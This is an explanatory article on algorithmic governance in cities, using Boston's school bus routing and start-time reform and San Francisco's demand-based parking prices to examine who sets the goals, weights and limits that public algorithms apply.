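# Algorithmic governance of smart cities: who designs, tunes and supervises the rules that city algorithms enforce

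## What it means to hand a city's rules to software

A smart city is a city whose government uses networked sensors, data and software to help run public services. The term is loose; in *Smart cities, algorithmic technocracy and new urban technocrats*, Kitchin, Coletta and colleagues apply it to everything from control rooms and predictive policing to smart parking, electricity meters and rubbish trucks that change their routes from day to day. Much of this equipment only informs people, like a sign that shows drivers how many spaces are free in a car park. But a system that raises the price of those spaces as they fill up applies a rule that somebody had to write. Algorithmic governance means using software to apply, enforce or adjust public rules, with or without a person confirming each decision.

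Governments used software to apply rules to paperwork before they used it to run city streets. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced the change in the Dutch office that awarded student grants. Its officials once had enormous freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The office began using computers around the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print the officer's decision. But an office has to standardise a step before it can automate it, so officials had to replace more of their judgement with fixed procedure each time the computer took on a new task.

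Bovens and Zouridis divide the change into three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, the official who meets the citizen decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official fills in a template, and a digital decision tree leaves little room for choice. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles the cases, and system analysts and software designers become the key actors. Discretion, the freedom to decide how a rule applies to a particular case, moves to the people who design the system, who exercise it once, in advance, for everybody. This helps the girl who could sew but hurts anyone whose circumstances the designers failed to foresee.

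Software that applies a city's rules may still involve people. Kitchin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those in which people make the key decisions ("in the loop"), those that run by themselves under an operator who can intervene ("on the loop"), and those that run with no human oversight ("off the loop").

### The questions a city has to answer

In *Algorithmic Governance in Smart Cities*, the computer scientists Zambonelli, Salim and colleagues (2018) considered what happens when a city hands the rules for all its services to software. They started from modest early examples, such as traffic lights that respond to the flow of cars and buses that follow demand, and imagined a city whose entire management would run automatically and unsupervised. They examined no working system, and their forecast is weaker than their list of questions. They asked who decides which algorithms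 run; if politicians set the rules, who develops the software and checks that it follows them; who tunes the parameters, and how; what the objective function and termination condition look like; what happens if two algorithms conflict; and who is responsible for bugs.

Several of these are engineers' terms. An invented example, with invented numbers, makes them exact.

Suppose a city fits its public bins with sensors that report every morning how full they are. It replaces its fixed weekly round with software that sends trucks only to bins that are at least 80 per cent full. That level is a threshold, the point at which a measurement or score triggers an action.

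The software then needs a route through the bins on the day's list, and a way to tell a good route from a bad one. The objective function is the quantity that the chosen route should make as small as possible (in other systems, as large as possible). Kilometres driven is the obvious candidate. The city might also care about overflowing bins, and combine the two:

*C = D + wH*

Here *D* is the distance in kilometres, *H* is the number of hours that bins stand overflowing, and *w* is a weight. If *w* is 2, an hour of overflow counts as much as two kilometres of driving, and if *w* is 0, overflow is ignored. The weight and the threshold are both parameters, numbers that people set and the system then applies.

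A constraint is a condition that every acceptable route must meet: no truck above its legal load, no shift longer than eight hours, no bin left for more than seven days. Unlike a weighted term in the objective, a broken constraint cannot be offset by saving enough kilometres.

Finally, the program follows a stopping rule, the condition under which it halts and returns an answer. It does not compare every route, because a truck can visit twenty bins in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and a large city has far more than twenty bins. It might instead search for ten minutes and return the best route it has found by then.

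Small changes to these numbers affect particular streets. A bin outside a market that gains 25 points a day reads 75 on the third morning and 100 on the fourth. With the threshold at 80, the truck comes on the fourth morning, when the bin is already full. With the threshold at 70, it comes on the third, and the city pays for a third more visits. Without the seven-day constraint, rubbish in a quiet street's bin that gains 4 points a day could sit for twenty days under the 80 per cent rule. Deleting that constraint to save fuel would therefore reduce collections in the quiet street but not at the market.

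### Two ways for a system to end

Zambonelli and colleagues do not define "termination condition". A programmer would take it to mean the stopping rule, here ten minutes, which an engineer can set alone. It could also mean a withdrawal condition, under which the city stops using the system. For instance, the city might return to weekly rounds if, after a year, complaints about full bins exceed their old level. That is a decision about money, jobs and the quality of a public service, and nothing in the routing program will trigger it. Someone has to write the condition down, collect the complaints and have the authority to act on them.

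That authority is close to the core of accountability. In *Accountability and Transparency in Urban AI*, Jameson (2024) adopts Mark Bovens's definition, standard in public administration, under which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum that has the power to say no. Jameson argues that when stopping is not an option, accountability becomes only a virtue that officials allude to. Documentation alone does not provide accountability, because a city may publish every detail of the bin software without revealing who judged an 80 per cent threshold good enough, or why.

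### Algocracy

Handing rules to software could take power away from elected bodies. Zambonelli and colleagues give the example of visa systems that clear some passports at once and send others for further scrutiny. As long as the settings match the law, they argue, power still rests with the government and the people who voted for it. But when politicians rely on software that they cannot check against the law, power passes to the algorithms, or to the few people who design them. This is called algocracy.

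The philosopher John Danaher gave the worry a more careful form in 2016, in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" neutrally, for any system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. His concern is opacity, not the familiar complaint that such systems gather data in secret. People may know that a system exists and what data it holds, and still be unable to understand how it reaches its decisions. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, even where the results are good, because legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and this reliance reduces the scope for both.

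Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the machine. Danaher thinks that knowing the purpose is not enough and that the workers have already begun to imprison themselves. He fears the same on a larger scale in public decisions, where a government that coerces its citizens must also respect them as moral equals. People a tax-evasion algorithm can single out should be able to examine the factors it uses, though not every line of code.

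The argument depends on the claim that reliance on algorithms must reduce understanding. Danaher gives three obstacles to building systems that people can follow: companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data in ways that even programmers struggle to explain, and new software sits on top of layers of old software. These obstacles do not apply equally to every system. The bin threshold is a single number that any resident could understand in a minute, so it is opaque only if a contract or a department keeps it secret. A council can vote to disclose the threshold, but a vote cannot make a machine-learning model understandable.

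Danaher does not want cities to remove such systems. Algorithms predict better than human experts in some fields, and officials have biases of their own, as the Dutch grants office showed with its allowance for girls, though he adds that designers can build their biases into software too. He is pessimistic about human review, the usual remedy. Few citizens or judges could review a complex system without help, so they would rely on experts, and rule by algorithm would give way to rule by those who know most, or "epistocracy". This objection also weakens the case for relying on an auditor, but it is less damaging where the auditor reports to an elected council that can read the findings and act on them.

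### Grey boxes, participation and the plug

Zambonelli and colleagues are more hopeful. Their main remedy is "grey-box" code, which citizens could read and partly change. They propose that some code, like ordinary laws, be easy to change by direct democratic means, and that some, like a constitution, be almost fixed. In the bin system, a neighbourhood might vote on its own threshold, changing the seven-day rule might need a decision of the full council, and the engineers might keep control of the route-finding program. For this to work, the readable layer has to be written in something like plain "if this, then that" rules, and the public needs a basic education in computing, which Zambonelli and colleagues found missing from high schools in most countries.

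Grey-box code suits systems whose behaviour depends on a few numbers that people have chosen. It helps much less with a model that has learned thousands of weights from old case files, because people cannot sensibly vote on those weights.

The authors also want residents to watch the results, report faults together and help run the systems as partners. Experience so far is discouraging. A draft of the *International guidelines on people-centred smart cities* (2025) from UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for towns and cities, says that 20 per cent of residents actively take part in smart-city initiatives, and 51 per cent of public authorities report difficulty in engaging their communities. Another proposal is to give each citizen a personal "algorithmic guardian" to watch the other algorithms. Danaher's earlier objection to a similar idea applies here too, because most people could not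 build such a guardian and would have to trust whoever built it for them.

Finally, Zambonelli and colleagues write that people must be able to stop using a system that keeps failing, as a householder can turn off automatic heating and control it manually. They acknowledge that this is not always simple, since a passenger cannot safely switch off a self-driving car at speed unless someone is ready to take the wheel. Cities can develop the same problem gradually. If a waste department has dismissed the people who planned the old collection rounds and let the old contracts lapse, it can still switch off the software, but it has no ready replacement. The article does not settle how bad the failures must be before a system is switched off, or who should decide.

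### The case in favour

Tim O'Reilly, founder of a publishing house for computer books, had looked at the same prospect in 2013 and liked it. In *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, his chapter in the collection *Beyond Transparency*, he complained that governments write rules and then rarely find out whether the rules work. Autopilots, fraud detection and spam filters run on constant measurement and adjustment, and he thought regulation should too. He set four conditions for success:

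1. a deep understanding of the desired outcome;
2. real-time measurement of whether the system is achieving it;
3. algorithms that make adjustments as new data come in;
4. a periodic, deeper analysis of whether the algorithms themselves are correct and perform as expected.

Under this plan, laws would state goals, rights and limits, and could remain in place for a long time. Regulations would resemble code, and officials would constantly update them to pursue those goals. Tolls and parking charges could vary with demand, and speed limits with traffic and weather.

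O'Reilly agrees with the worriers more than his tone suggests. His fourth condition is in effect an audit, and he wanted the data behind decisions to be public where possible. He also warned that agencies would find new uses for data they had collected for something else. The dispute is about his first condition. His best example is central banking, where people disagree about interest rates but mostly accept the aims. Many city services have no such settled aim. A bin round could reasonably aim for fewer kilometres, clean market streets or equal service for quiet streets, but no route does best on all three. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, in *Algorithmic regulation*, defines such systems as ones that adjust themselves to attain a "pre-specified goal", which leaves open who specifies it.

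In a reply excerpted on the P2P Foundation's blog as *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*, the critic Evgeny Morozov accused O'Reilly of offering "politics without politics", in which more data would dissolve conflicts that are really about interests and ideas. The criticism is somewhat unfair, since O'Reilly leaves goals to legislatures, but it does apply to a weakness in the division between lasting laws and constantly updated code. An official can change the trucks' goal without any change in the law, by changing *w* from 2 to 0.

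### Who makes the choices

In practice, such an official is probably someone few residents could name. Kitchin and colleagues describe a new class of "urban technocrats" in city government: chief information, technology and data officers, data scientists and project managers, many of them from industry or universities. They are surrounded by consultants, researchers and suppliers who largely agree that technology is the way to fix urban problems. Some of these advisers also have products to sell. IBM, Cisco and Microsoft, for example, are among the lead partners of the Smart City Council, which offers cities guidance.

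In Dublin, Kitchin and colleagues found that local politicians and the public had almost no part in forming the city's smart-city programme or choosing its projects. Dublin may be an extreme case, since it had no mayor and the chief executives of four local authorities largely ran the city. The researchers also found limits to what technocrats could do. Departments resisted, early products had disappointed, and some suppliers had tied cities into bad contracts, so the fully automatic city described in the 2018 article was still a long way off.

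Elected executives can also gain from the arrangement. The essay *Governing by Algorithm*, in the magazine Liberal Currents, observes that mayors and departments bring in these systems through purchasing contracts and pilot projects, so policy changes without debate on a new law. The essay argues that this matters most where software comes between residents and the state, as when it sorts complaints or screens welfare claims. It matters less in maintenance scheduling, which was never very democratic.

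Six kinds of actor can share these powers, and each can have a role in the bin system. The council can write the seven-day rule into law and approve the funding. The mayor can launch, defend or end the project. The sanitation department runs the system and probably sets the 80 per cent threshold. The vendor, the company that supplies the software under contract, writes the route-finding code and may own it. An auditor from outside the department can compare the sensor records with what the trucks did. Residents can report an overflowing bin, but they can argue about the threshold only if someone has published it.

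## How Boston chose what its school timetable should optimise

A school bus that drops off its passengers at 7:30 can serve a second school at 8:30 and a third at 9:30. A district that spreads out its starting times therefore needs fewer buses, but some children have to start very early or finish late. In 2017 the Boston Public Schools asked a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to redesign the bus routes and starting times together. The district kept the new routes but withdrew the new starting times within a month of announcing them.

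### The old timetable and the competition

Boston's old school timetable came from a 1990 policy that put the public schools into three tiers, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and required the tiers to exchange times every five years. According to *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), the MIT team's account of its work, nobody enforced the exchange and most schools kept their times. The team calls the 2017 plan the first reform in thirty years, though there had been a smaller attempt. *A National Roundup* (Gewertz, 2007) reported a unanimous vote to let ten high schools try starting between 7:45 and 8:30, when most started at 7:20.

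Ten years later, 74 per cent of Boston's high school students still started before 8:00. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers, because their body clocks shift during puberty. The old start times also favoured richer families, because elementary schools in their neighbourhoods tended to start later. Ten per cent of white students started before 8:00, compared with 30 per cent of black students, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*.

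Officials could not easily work out what a better timetable would cost. Ten employees drew up the bus routes by hand, which took 3,000 hours, according to The 74. Every new set of starting times would have meant routing the whole city again. Transport already used more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget.

The district sought help through a contest, the Transportation Challenge, instead of ordinary procurement. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, describes the terms in the first part of a 2019 essay for The Regulatory Review. The contest offered $15,000 in prize money for two programs, one to route the buses and one to set the starting times. The task was entirely technical, and contestants did not have to provide a way to explain the results to families or let them try alternatives. Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at MIT's Operations Research Center, won both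 parts with two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

### Routing the buses

The team named its routing program BiRD, for Bi-objective Routing Decomposition. BiRD takes the starting times as given and works in five steps.

1. It assigns each student to a stop within the permitted walking distance. It minimises the number of stops plus a weighted total of the distance walked, and it can exclude stops across a dangerous road. For a student who needs collection at the door, home is the only permitted stop.
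2. For one school at a time, it builds possible trips. It begins at a random stop and keeps adding whichever stop gives the shortest trip, until the bus is full or a student would ride for too long. After many repetitions it has a large pool of trips, and it picks a set that reaches every stop, weighing the number of trips against the time students spend on board.
3. It changes that weight and repeats the second step. Each school now has several complete plans, or scenarios, some with many short trips and others with fewer, longer ones.
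4. It selects one scenario for every school in the district at once, so that as few buses as possible can cover all the trips by going from school to school.
5. It gives each bus its full itinerary for the morning and afternoon.

The fourth step is the team's main contribution. The cheapest plan for one school may consist of long trips that finish too late for the bus to reach another school, so choosing the best plan for each school separately can work poorly for the city. In tests on invented districts, giving the program two scenarios per school instead of one cut the number of buses by about 20 per cent.

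The program found a solution for Boston that used 530 buses, compared with 650 for the hand-drawn routes. The team estimated that this would save $10 million to $15 million a year. The district was more cautious and removed 50 buses in the first year, for a reported saving of about $5 million a year, while the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. These figures come from the team and its client, the district. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* gives an estimate of $3 million to $5 million and adds that the saving is hard to isolate because enrolment and other costs keep changing.

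The program also led Boston officials to change a long-standing rule that students of any age might have to walk up to half a mile to a bus stop. They learned from the model that a shorter limit for younger children would cost very little, which they had no way of knowing before, so the district adopted one. K-12 Dive reported in 2019 that most students now walked no more than a fifth of a mile.

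### Searching for starting times

Starting times are harder to choose, because moving a school's start changes which trips the same bus can make. If each of Boston's 125 public schools could start at any ten-minute mark from 7:30 to 9:30, the number of possible timetables would have 140 digits, so even a fast routing program could not work out the cost of each one.

The team therefore used a stand-in for the cost of buses, which looks at trips two at a time. If a bus can serve one trip and then another, with a gap of *g* minutes between them, the pair receives the score

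*c = −(T − g) / T*

where *T* is the longest gap worth considering. With *T* at 30 minutes, a gap of 6 minutes scores −0.8 and a gap of 24 minutes scores −0.2. Lower is better, because the bus wastes less time. A pair that no bus could serve in sequence scores 0. The sum over all pairs of trips gives a rough measure of how well a timetable reuses its buses. Used alone, this measure produced too few early and late starts, so the team added a term that rewards spreading schools across the morning.

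The program then improves a timetable by local search. It picks a few schools at random, keeps the other schools' times fixed, and finds the best times for those few, which takes seconds. It repeats this with new random groups until it finds no further improvement. The result may not be the best possible timetable. If the program has tried every group of *n* schools without finding an improvement, any better timetable must change at least *n* + 1 schools at once. Boston's schools form 7,750 pairs and 317,750 groups of three, so the computation needed to check every group grows quickly with *n*.

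Such a search can get stuck, as an invented example shows. A high school starts at 7:30 and a nearby elementary school at 8:30, one bus serves both, and the district would like them to swap times. Suppose each bus adds 10 penalty points and each school at the wrong hour adds 3, so the present timetable scores 16. Moving either school alone would put both at the same hour and require a second bus, raising the score to 23. A search that moves one school at a time therefore stops at 16, while one that moves two at a time finds the swap, which scores 10.

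The team therefore ran the search repeatedly from random starting points and kept the best result. In its tests, this helped more than moving larger groups of schools. Repeating the search does not prove that a timetable is the best possible, even by the approximate measure of bus costs. BiRD has the same limitation. The team could not say how far 530 buses was from the minimum, because nobody has a good way to calculate the fewest buses a large district needs.

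When the team let the starting times change, it found a timetable that needed only 450 buses. The district could have asked for that timetable, but starting times also affect parents' lives, teenagers' health and equity, as Martin told Education Week (2019). Choosing a timetable only to save buses would ignore those effects.

### What the district chose to value

The district began by inviting parents and staff, in the autumn of 2016, to score every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time counted as 1 and least favourite as 0, then averaged them for each school. A parent's answer counted twice as much as a staff member's, a ratio the district chose before anybody had discussed the weights in the timetable.

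Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular overall, but parents disagreed widely, even within a single school. The team calculated that each extra point on the satisfaction score could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Fewer people replied at schools with many disadvantaged students, so the team could not tell from the survey whether poorer families wanted different times for their younger children.

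The district gave up on maximising satisfaction and looked for aims that people shared. Bertsimas and colleagues list four that emerged from its consultations: more high school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary students finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education students, and lower bus spending to free money for classrooms. The district also wanted to pursue all four equitably.

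The program combines such aims in a weighted sum, as the bin example did with distance and overflow. The district chooses the aims and their weights. The team explored tens of thousands of combinations, and officials chose a timetable labelled "Optimal" in the paper, though it can only be optimal for a particular list of aims and set of weights.

That list could have included keeping schools near their existing times. The paper's appendix describes a term that penalises any move away from a school's current time, one of the possibilities the team explored with the district. Goodman recounts that administrators told the School Committee they had chosen their goals over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

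A small example shows how much depends on that choice. Option A needs 10 buses and moves 1 school. Option B needs 8 buses and moves 3. The district compares them by

*cost = buses + w × schools moved*

so option A costs 10 + *w* and option B costs 8 + 3*w*.

| Weight on each school moved (*w*) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | B |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 | B |
| 1 | 11 | 11 | tie |
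| 2 | 12 | 14 | A |

B is better when *w* is below 1, and A is better when it is above 1. The weight is the number of extra buses the district would run to spare one school a change, and data about roads or buses cannot determine it. Leaving disruption off the list is the same as setting *w* to 0.

According to the abstract of *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the new starting times would save an additional $12 million a year and change the times at 85 per cent of schools, or about 106 of the 125. That is a saving of roughly $113,000 a year for each school changed. Someone who cared only about money and disruption would have preferred the old timetable if they thought leaving an average school alone was worth more than that, though someone who also cared about teenagers' sleep would have accepted more disruption.

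Counting schools is a crude measure of disruption, however. The median change was one hour, but some schools would have moved by two hours or more. The team's term could grow with the size of the move, so that, for example, one two-hour change counted as much as four one-hour changes. The district could also have set a constraint. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the developers could have ruled out extremes such as schools letting out at 1:30 in the afternoon, though presumably the timetable would then have done less well on the other aims.

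### The vote and the revolt

In December 2017 the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved a policy that future timetables should optimise the district's criteria. The Boston Teachers Union reported that most high schools would start at or after 8:00 and younger children would leave before 4:00 whenever possible. These general aims were easy to support, but the times for individual schools, which the district released the same month, caused difficulty.

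By the district's criteria, the new timetable was a great improvement. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. Goodman also reports results by race in the second part of her essay, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Around 54 per cent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, the hour most families liked. Under the old timetable, that hour was the most common start time only for white students, 39 per cent of whom started then.

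Families looked up their own schools and found that some elementary schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Parents with children at different schools might have to manage three bus schedules, and some teenagers would finish too late for jobs or sports. Families had nine months to prepare. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 testified against the plan, and five city councillors wrote to the School Committee to ask for a delay. At the committee's meeting, parents held signs reading "Families over algorithms".

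The Henderson School would open much earlier, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*, although it taught high school students, whom the district wanted to start later. The district had also promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic students. The Henderson's new time may be explained by the team's model, which treated priority for special education as a weighted score that gains elsewhere could outweigh, rather than as a constraint.

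Superintendent Tommy Chang defended the plan on grounds of racial equity. Karp, a father opposed to the changes, reports and disputes this argument in his column *BPS Parent*. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also disputed it, arguing that poorer households, which already have less flexibility, would find it hardest to rearrange their days. The Boston Education Justice Alliance, in the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents students*, objected to the lack of transparency and to children as young as four starting school at 7:15.

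The district withdrew the timetable on 22 December. Chang later resigned.

It is hard to tell how many families the plan would have pleased, partly because survey response was low at disadvantaged schools. When the developers met Ito in the new year, they showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, though only about 15 per cent of families in the school system were white. He suspected that satisfied families had paid less attention. That is plausible, and people seldom demonstrate in support of a timetable. But the photograph does not show that the absent families approved, and the civil rights groups had given a reason why many might not.

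### Who was at fault

Goodman describes "algorithmic scapegoating", in which parents blamed the software for decisions that officials had made and for a failure of the political process. The district had reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other means. But it asked them about their values in the abstract, and they had almost no contact with the model, so they could not see how the aims traded off against one another or what would happen if the weights changed.

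Goodman would have let residents work with a trial version before the district settled on a plan. They might then have asked for more stability, even if that meant less equity. She also wanted a "due process tool" to show families how changing their own school's schedule would affect the rest of the city. The competition had not asked for one, so the winning team had no reason to build it.

Her point about equity is probably the strongest in the essay. She distinguishes three things the word could mean: an equal share of unpopular starting times, an equal share of disruption, or times that reflect what different families need. The mathematics does not settle which is right. The team's appendix measures inequity as

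*(average cost in group 1 − average cost in group 2)²*

where the groups are two sets of schools. Someone still has to define "cost". If it is the unpopularity of the starting time, minimising this expression spreads the early mornings evenly. If it is the distance from the old starting time, it spreads the upheaval evenly. And a cost that counted a change more heavily for parents with rigid working hours would come closer to what the civil rights groups were asking for. Chang was relying on the first definition. The district even acknowledged, in its own equity statement, that change might be especially hard on lower-income families, but none of its four aims addressed that hardship.

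The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts had reached a similar conclusion about the software during the protests. Kade Crockford, who directed its technology programme, wrote an opinion piece with Ito, *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017), published on the day of the withdrawal. They criticised the changes but blamed the city's political process, which had determined how the program would balance people's interests. Ito later had second thoughts about the campaign. After hearing the developers' side, he came to think that the new timetable was better overall than the old one, and that people would have agreed if they had understood its aims.

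That seems too hopeful. A parent whose six-year-old would have to be in class at 7:15 could understand every aim and still object. Goodman acknowledges that too many families might have rejected the plan however well the district explained it, and that people who lose out from any redistribution will probably resist. Her remedy is more convincing as a way of finding a different plan than as a way of winning support for this one.

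Delarue, one of the developers, told MuckRock that their work was to calculate the cost of any set of starting times, so that districts could understand the policies they chose. Martin, another developer, added that an algorithm cannot choose a policy and will only "restrict your options to the good options". This is true once the aims are settled. But in the example above, option A is a good option only if somebody counts the schools that move. If nobody does, A is the more expensive plan, and a program that showed officials only the good options would omit it.

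Bertsimas and colleagues end their paper with a larger claim, that such a program lets leaders decide by an objective standard that the community has agreed on, free of the whims of special interests. Boston's community had agreed, at most, on some general aims. It had not agreed on how many buses a later high school start was worth, or how many children should change their mornings to make it possible. Bertsimas and colleagues also concede that the standard was incomplete when they call the protesting families' concerns legitimate and say that the model could include them as further objectives.

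But the developers are right that the old system was no more democratic. It had given poorer children worse times for decades, and when changing the whole timetable looked impossible, the best-connected schools were the most likely to win changes for themselves. The new model made those inequalities visible and estimated the cost of correcting them. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) observed that the algorithm may have worsened the conflict by making the choices so stark. The newspaper also worked with the team on a simulation that let readers vary the importance of cost, parents' preferences and students' health. This was much like the tool Goodman had in mind, but the district had already dropped the plan.

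### What became of the software

At first the team described the withdrawal as a delay that would give the district time to adjust the weights and constraints. But in 2019 Route Fifty reported that the district had still not made sweeping changes to starting times. William Eger, who managed the project for the district, told K-12 Dive that leaders wanted more community engagement so that parents could understand the trade-offs. Cancelling had been easy because the old timetable was still running, though the city gave up the savings and the later mornings for teenagers.

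The district kept using the routing program. By the program's third year, staff ran it every summer to produce a master schedule, then changed routes by hand as problems arose. The 74 reported that, two years in, the district was using around 620 buses and running nearly 400 fewer trips than before. The team's solution had used 530 buses, about 90 fewer.

Boston's buses continued to run late. In September 2019 a new superintendent, Brenda Cassellius, expressed concern about the delays and said she would re-evaluate the whole transport system. The delays alone do not show that the program was at fault, since Boston's buses had run later than those of other large districts before 2017. However, the model assumes that travel times are known in advance. The team allowed an extra 10 or 15 minutes at each school to absorb delays, but a bus that serves several schools in a row can still carry a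 delay from one to the next.

Boston kept working with the researchers. In the summer of 2021, it used a simplified version of another of their algorithms to compare costs and assign students to summer schools, according to Bertsimas and Delarue's *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*.

*Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, an article from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, reports that Bertsimas's company, Dynamic Ideas, developed a new version of the software and was in talks with almost 30 districts in 17 states. In 2019, the city's lawyer in Lowell, north-west of Boston, was reviewing a nondisclosure agreement from the developers' company. The agreement may protect only students' data. But the team had published its original routing code, so if a later customer's residents cannot inspect the system, it will be because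 of the contract rather than the mathematics.

Delarue and Martin took a different approach in San Francisco, working with Zhen Lian of the Yale School of Management. Their algorithms searched for thousands of reasonable timetables, which policymakers could explore with interactive tools. The district chose new starting times for the 2021–22 school year and saved more than $5 million in bus costs, according to the Darden School of Business, where Delarue was then teaching. This gives some support to Goodman's view that people should be able to work with the model before they decide. It is only a partial test, because the tools were for policymakers rather than parents, and San Francisco already had to comply with a law on later starts, while Boston could keep its existing timetable.

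## How San Francisco sets parking prices by a published rule

In San Francisco, the hourly price at a parking meter depends on how full the block has recently been. The price rises by 25 cents on crowded blocks and falls by 25 cents on underused ones. The city began this as a pilot called SFpark in 2011, and in December 2017 it voted to extend it to nearly 28,000 metered spaces. San Francisco's prices follow a single target, whereas Boston's officials had to weigh several contested aims. San Francisco's transportation code states both the target and the size of each price change.

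The economist William Vickrey similarly proposed in 1954 that cities charge just enough for kerbside parking to keep a space almost always free. Where parking is too cheap, drivers circle in search of a space, which researchers call cruising. Pierce and Shoup (2013), in *Getting the Prices Right*, list studies in which cruising made up between 8 and 74 per cent of traffic, and averaged 34 per cent. Researchers tend to study cruising on busy streets, so the average probably overstates the problem for a whole city.

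### The rule

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) calculates each block's average occupancy for different parts of the day, separately for weekdays and weekends, then looks up the price change. The pilot's numbers below come from SFMTA's *SFpark Pilot Project Evaluation* (2014), and the current ones come from the San Francisco Transportation Code.

| | Pilot, 2011–13 | Rule in 2026 |
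|---|---|---|
| 80% full or more | up $0.25 | up $0.25 |
| 60% to just under 80% | no change | no change |
| 30% to just under 60% | down $0.25 | down $0.25 |
| Under 30% | down $0.50 | down $0.25 |
| Lowest hourly price | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Highest hourly price | $6 | $14 |
| Time between changes | about eight weeks | at least 28 days |

Here is one invented block over three periods.

| Period | Price | Average occupancy | Next price |
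|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | 90% | $3.25 |
| 2 | $3.25 | 82% | $3.50 |
| 3 | $3.50 | 76% | $3.50 |

The price now stays at $3.50 until occupancy leaves the band. This process can settle on a price higher than the lowest one that meets the agency's goals, although the agency describes it as finding the lowest. For example, a block that is 65 per cent full at $4.00 stays at $4.00, even if $3.50 would also have kept it under 80 per cent.

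The rule can produce very different prices on neighbouring streets. Pierce and Shoup reported in Access Magazine that, after ten price changes, parking cost $3.50 an hour on one block of Chestnut Street and 50 cents on a block of Lombard Street, one street away. Occupancy on both blocks was within the target band.

Donald Shoup, the planning scholar who did most to revive Vickrey's idea, recommended aiming for 85 per cent occupancy. The SFMTA chose a lower band because a block that averages 85 per cent over several days will be full for some of that time. It also decided against prices that change from minute to minute because, according to its *Parking Pricing Policies* (2018), it wanted prices that drivers could easily understand.

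### Who sets the numbers

Before SFpark, the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, managed paid parking. Meters charged the same price all day, and price increases were often meant to balance the budget. In November 2007 voters approved Proposition A, which moved many parking decisions from the supervisors to the SFMTA. The *Preface to the Transportation Code* lists decisions that remain open to review, including those on meter zones and time limits but not those on meter rates.

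The mayor appoints the SFMTA's board of directors, and the supervisors confirm them. In November 2008 the board approved the pilot and let the agency's Director of Transportation set prices within a fixed range. It made the pilot permanent in 2014 and expanded it citywide in 2017. Section 402 of the code now sets the band, the 25-cent step, the floor, the ceiling and the 28-day minimum, and only the board can change them.

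Section 401 of the San Francisco Transportation Code lets the director set the rate at any meter without a vote, within the board's limits and policies. Changing the rule itself requires a board resolution, after public notice and a hearing. Before the 2017 vote, the SFMTA (2017) told its board that staff had offered briefings to the mayor's office and every supervisor, and presentations to nearly 60 business and advocacy groups, 13 of which took part. The alternatives in the board's papers were to keep the programme in the pilot areas only, or to cancel it and return to fixed prices.

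The director can set some prices outside the rule. Section 405 of the San Francisco Transportation Code allows rates of up to $18 an hour around stadiums and other venues during special events. A 2022 budget resolution of the SFMTA board allowed experimental parking rates lasting up to six months.

The programme was still running in 2026. SFMTA's *Citywide Meter Rate Adjustments* lists a round of changes on 13 July and another planned for 5 October, with a spreadsheet showing every change on every block. The price ceiling rose from $8 in 2017 to $13 in July 2025, and the code adds another dollar every year. Four changes a year can raise the price of a permanently crowded block by exactly the same amount, so a block just below the ceiling might never reach it. The ceiling will be $20 by July 2032 unless the board votes to stop it. This is a weaker limit than the board set for the pilot, when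 going above $6 would have required a new decision.

### Whether it worked

The agency designed the pilot so that it could measure the results. It applied the new prices in seven areas, with about 6,000 metered spaces, and left prices and meters unchanged in two control areas. It then compared spring 2011 with spring 2013, after ten price changes.

| | Pilot areas | Control areas |
|---|---|---|
| Time within the 60–80% target | up 31% | up 6% |
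| Time 90–100% full | down 16% | up 51% |
| Search time reported by drivers | 11 min 36 s to 6 min 36 s | 6 min 24 s to 5 min 36 s |
| Miles driven in search of a space | down 30% | down 6% |

The average meter price fell from $2.69 to $2.58, which helped the agency answer the suspicion that it only wanted money. Net parking revenue still rose by about $1.9 million a year, which the agency attributes to new meters that took credit cards and allowed longer stays.

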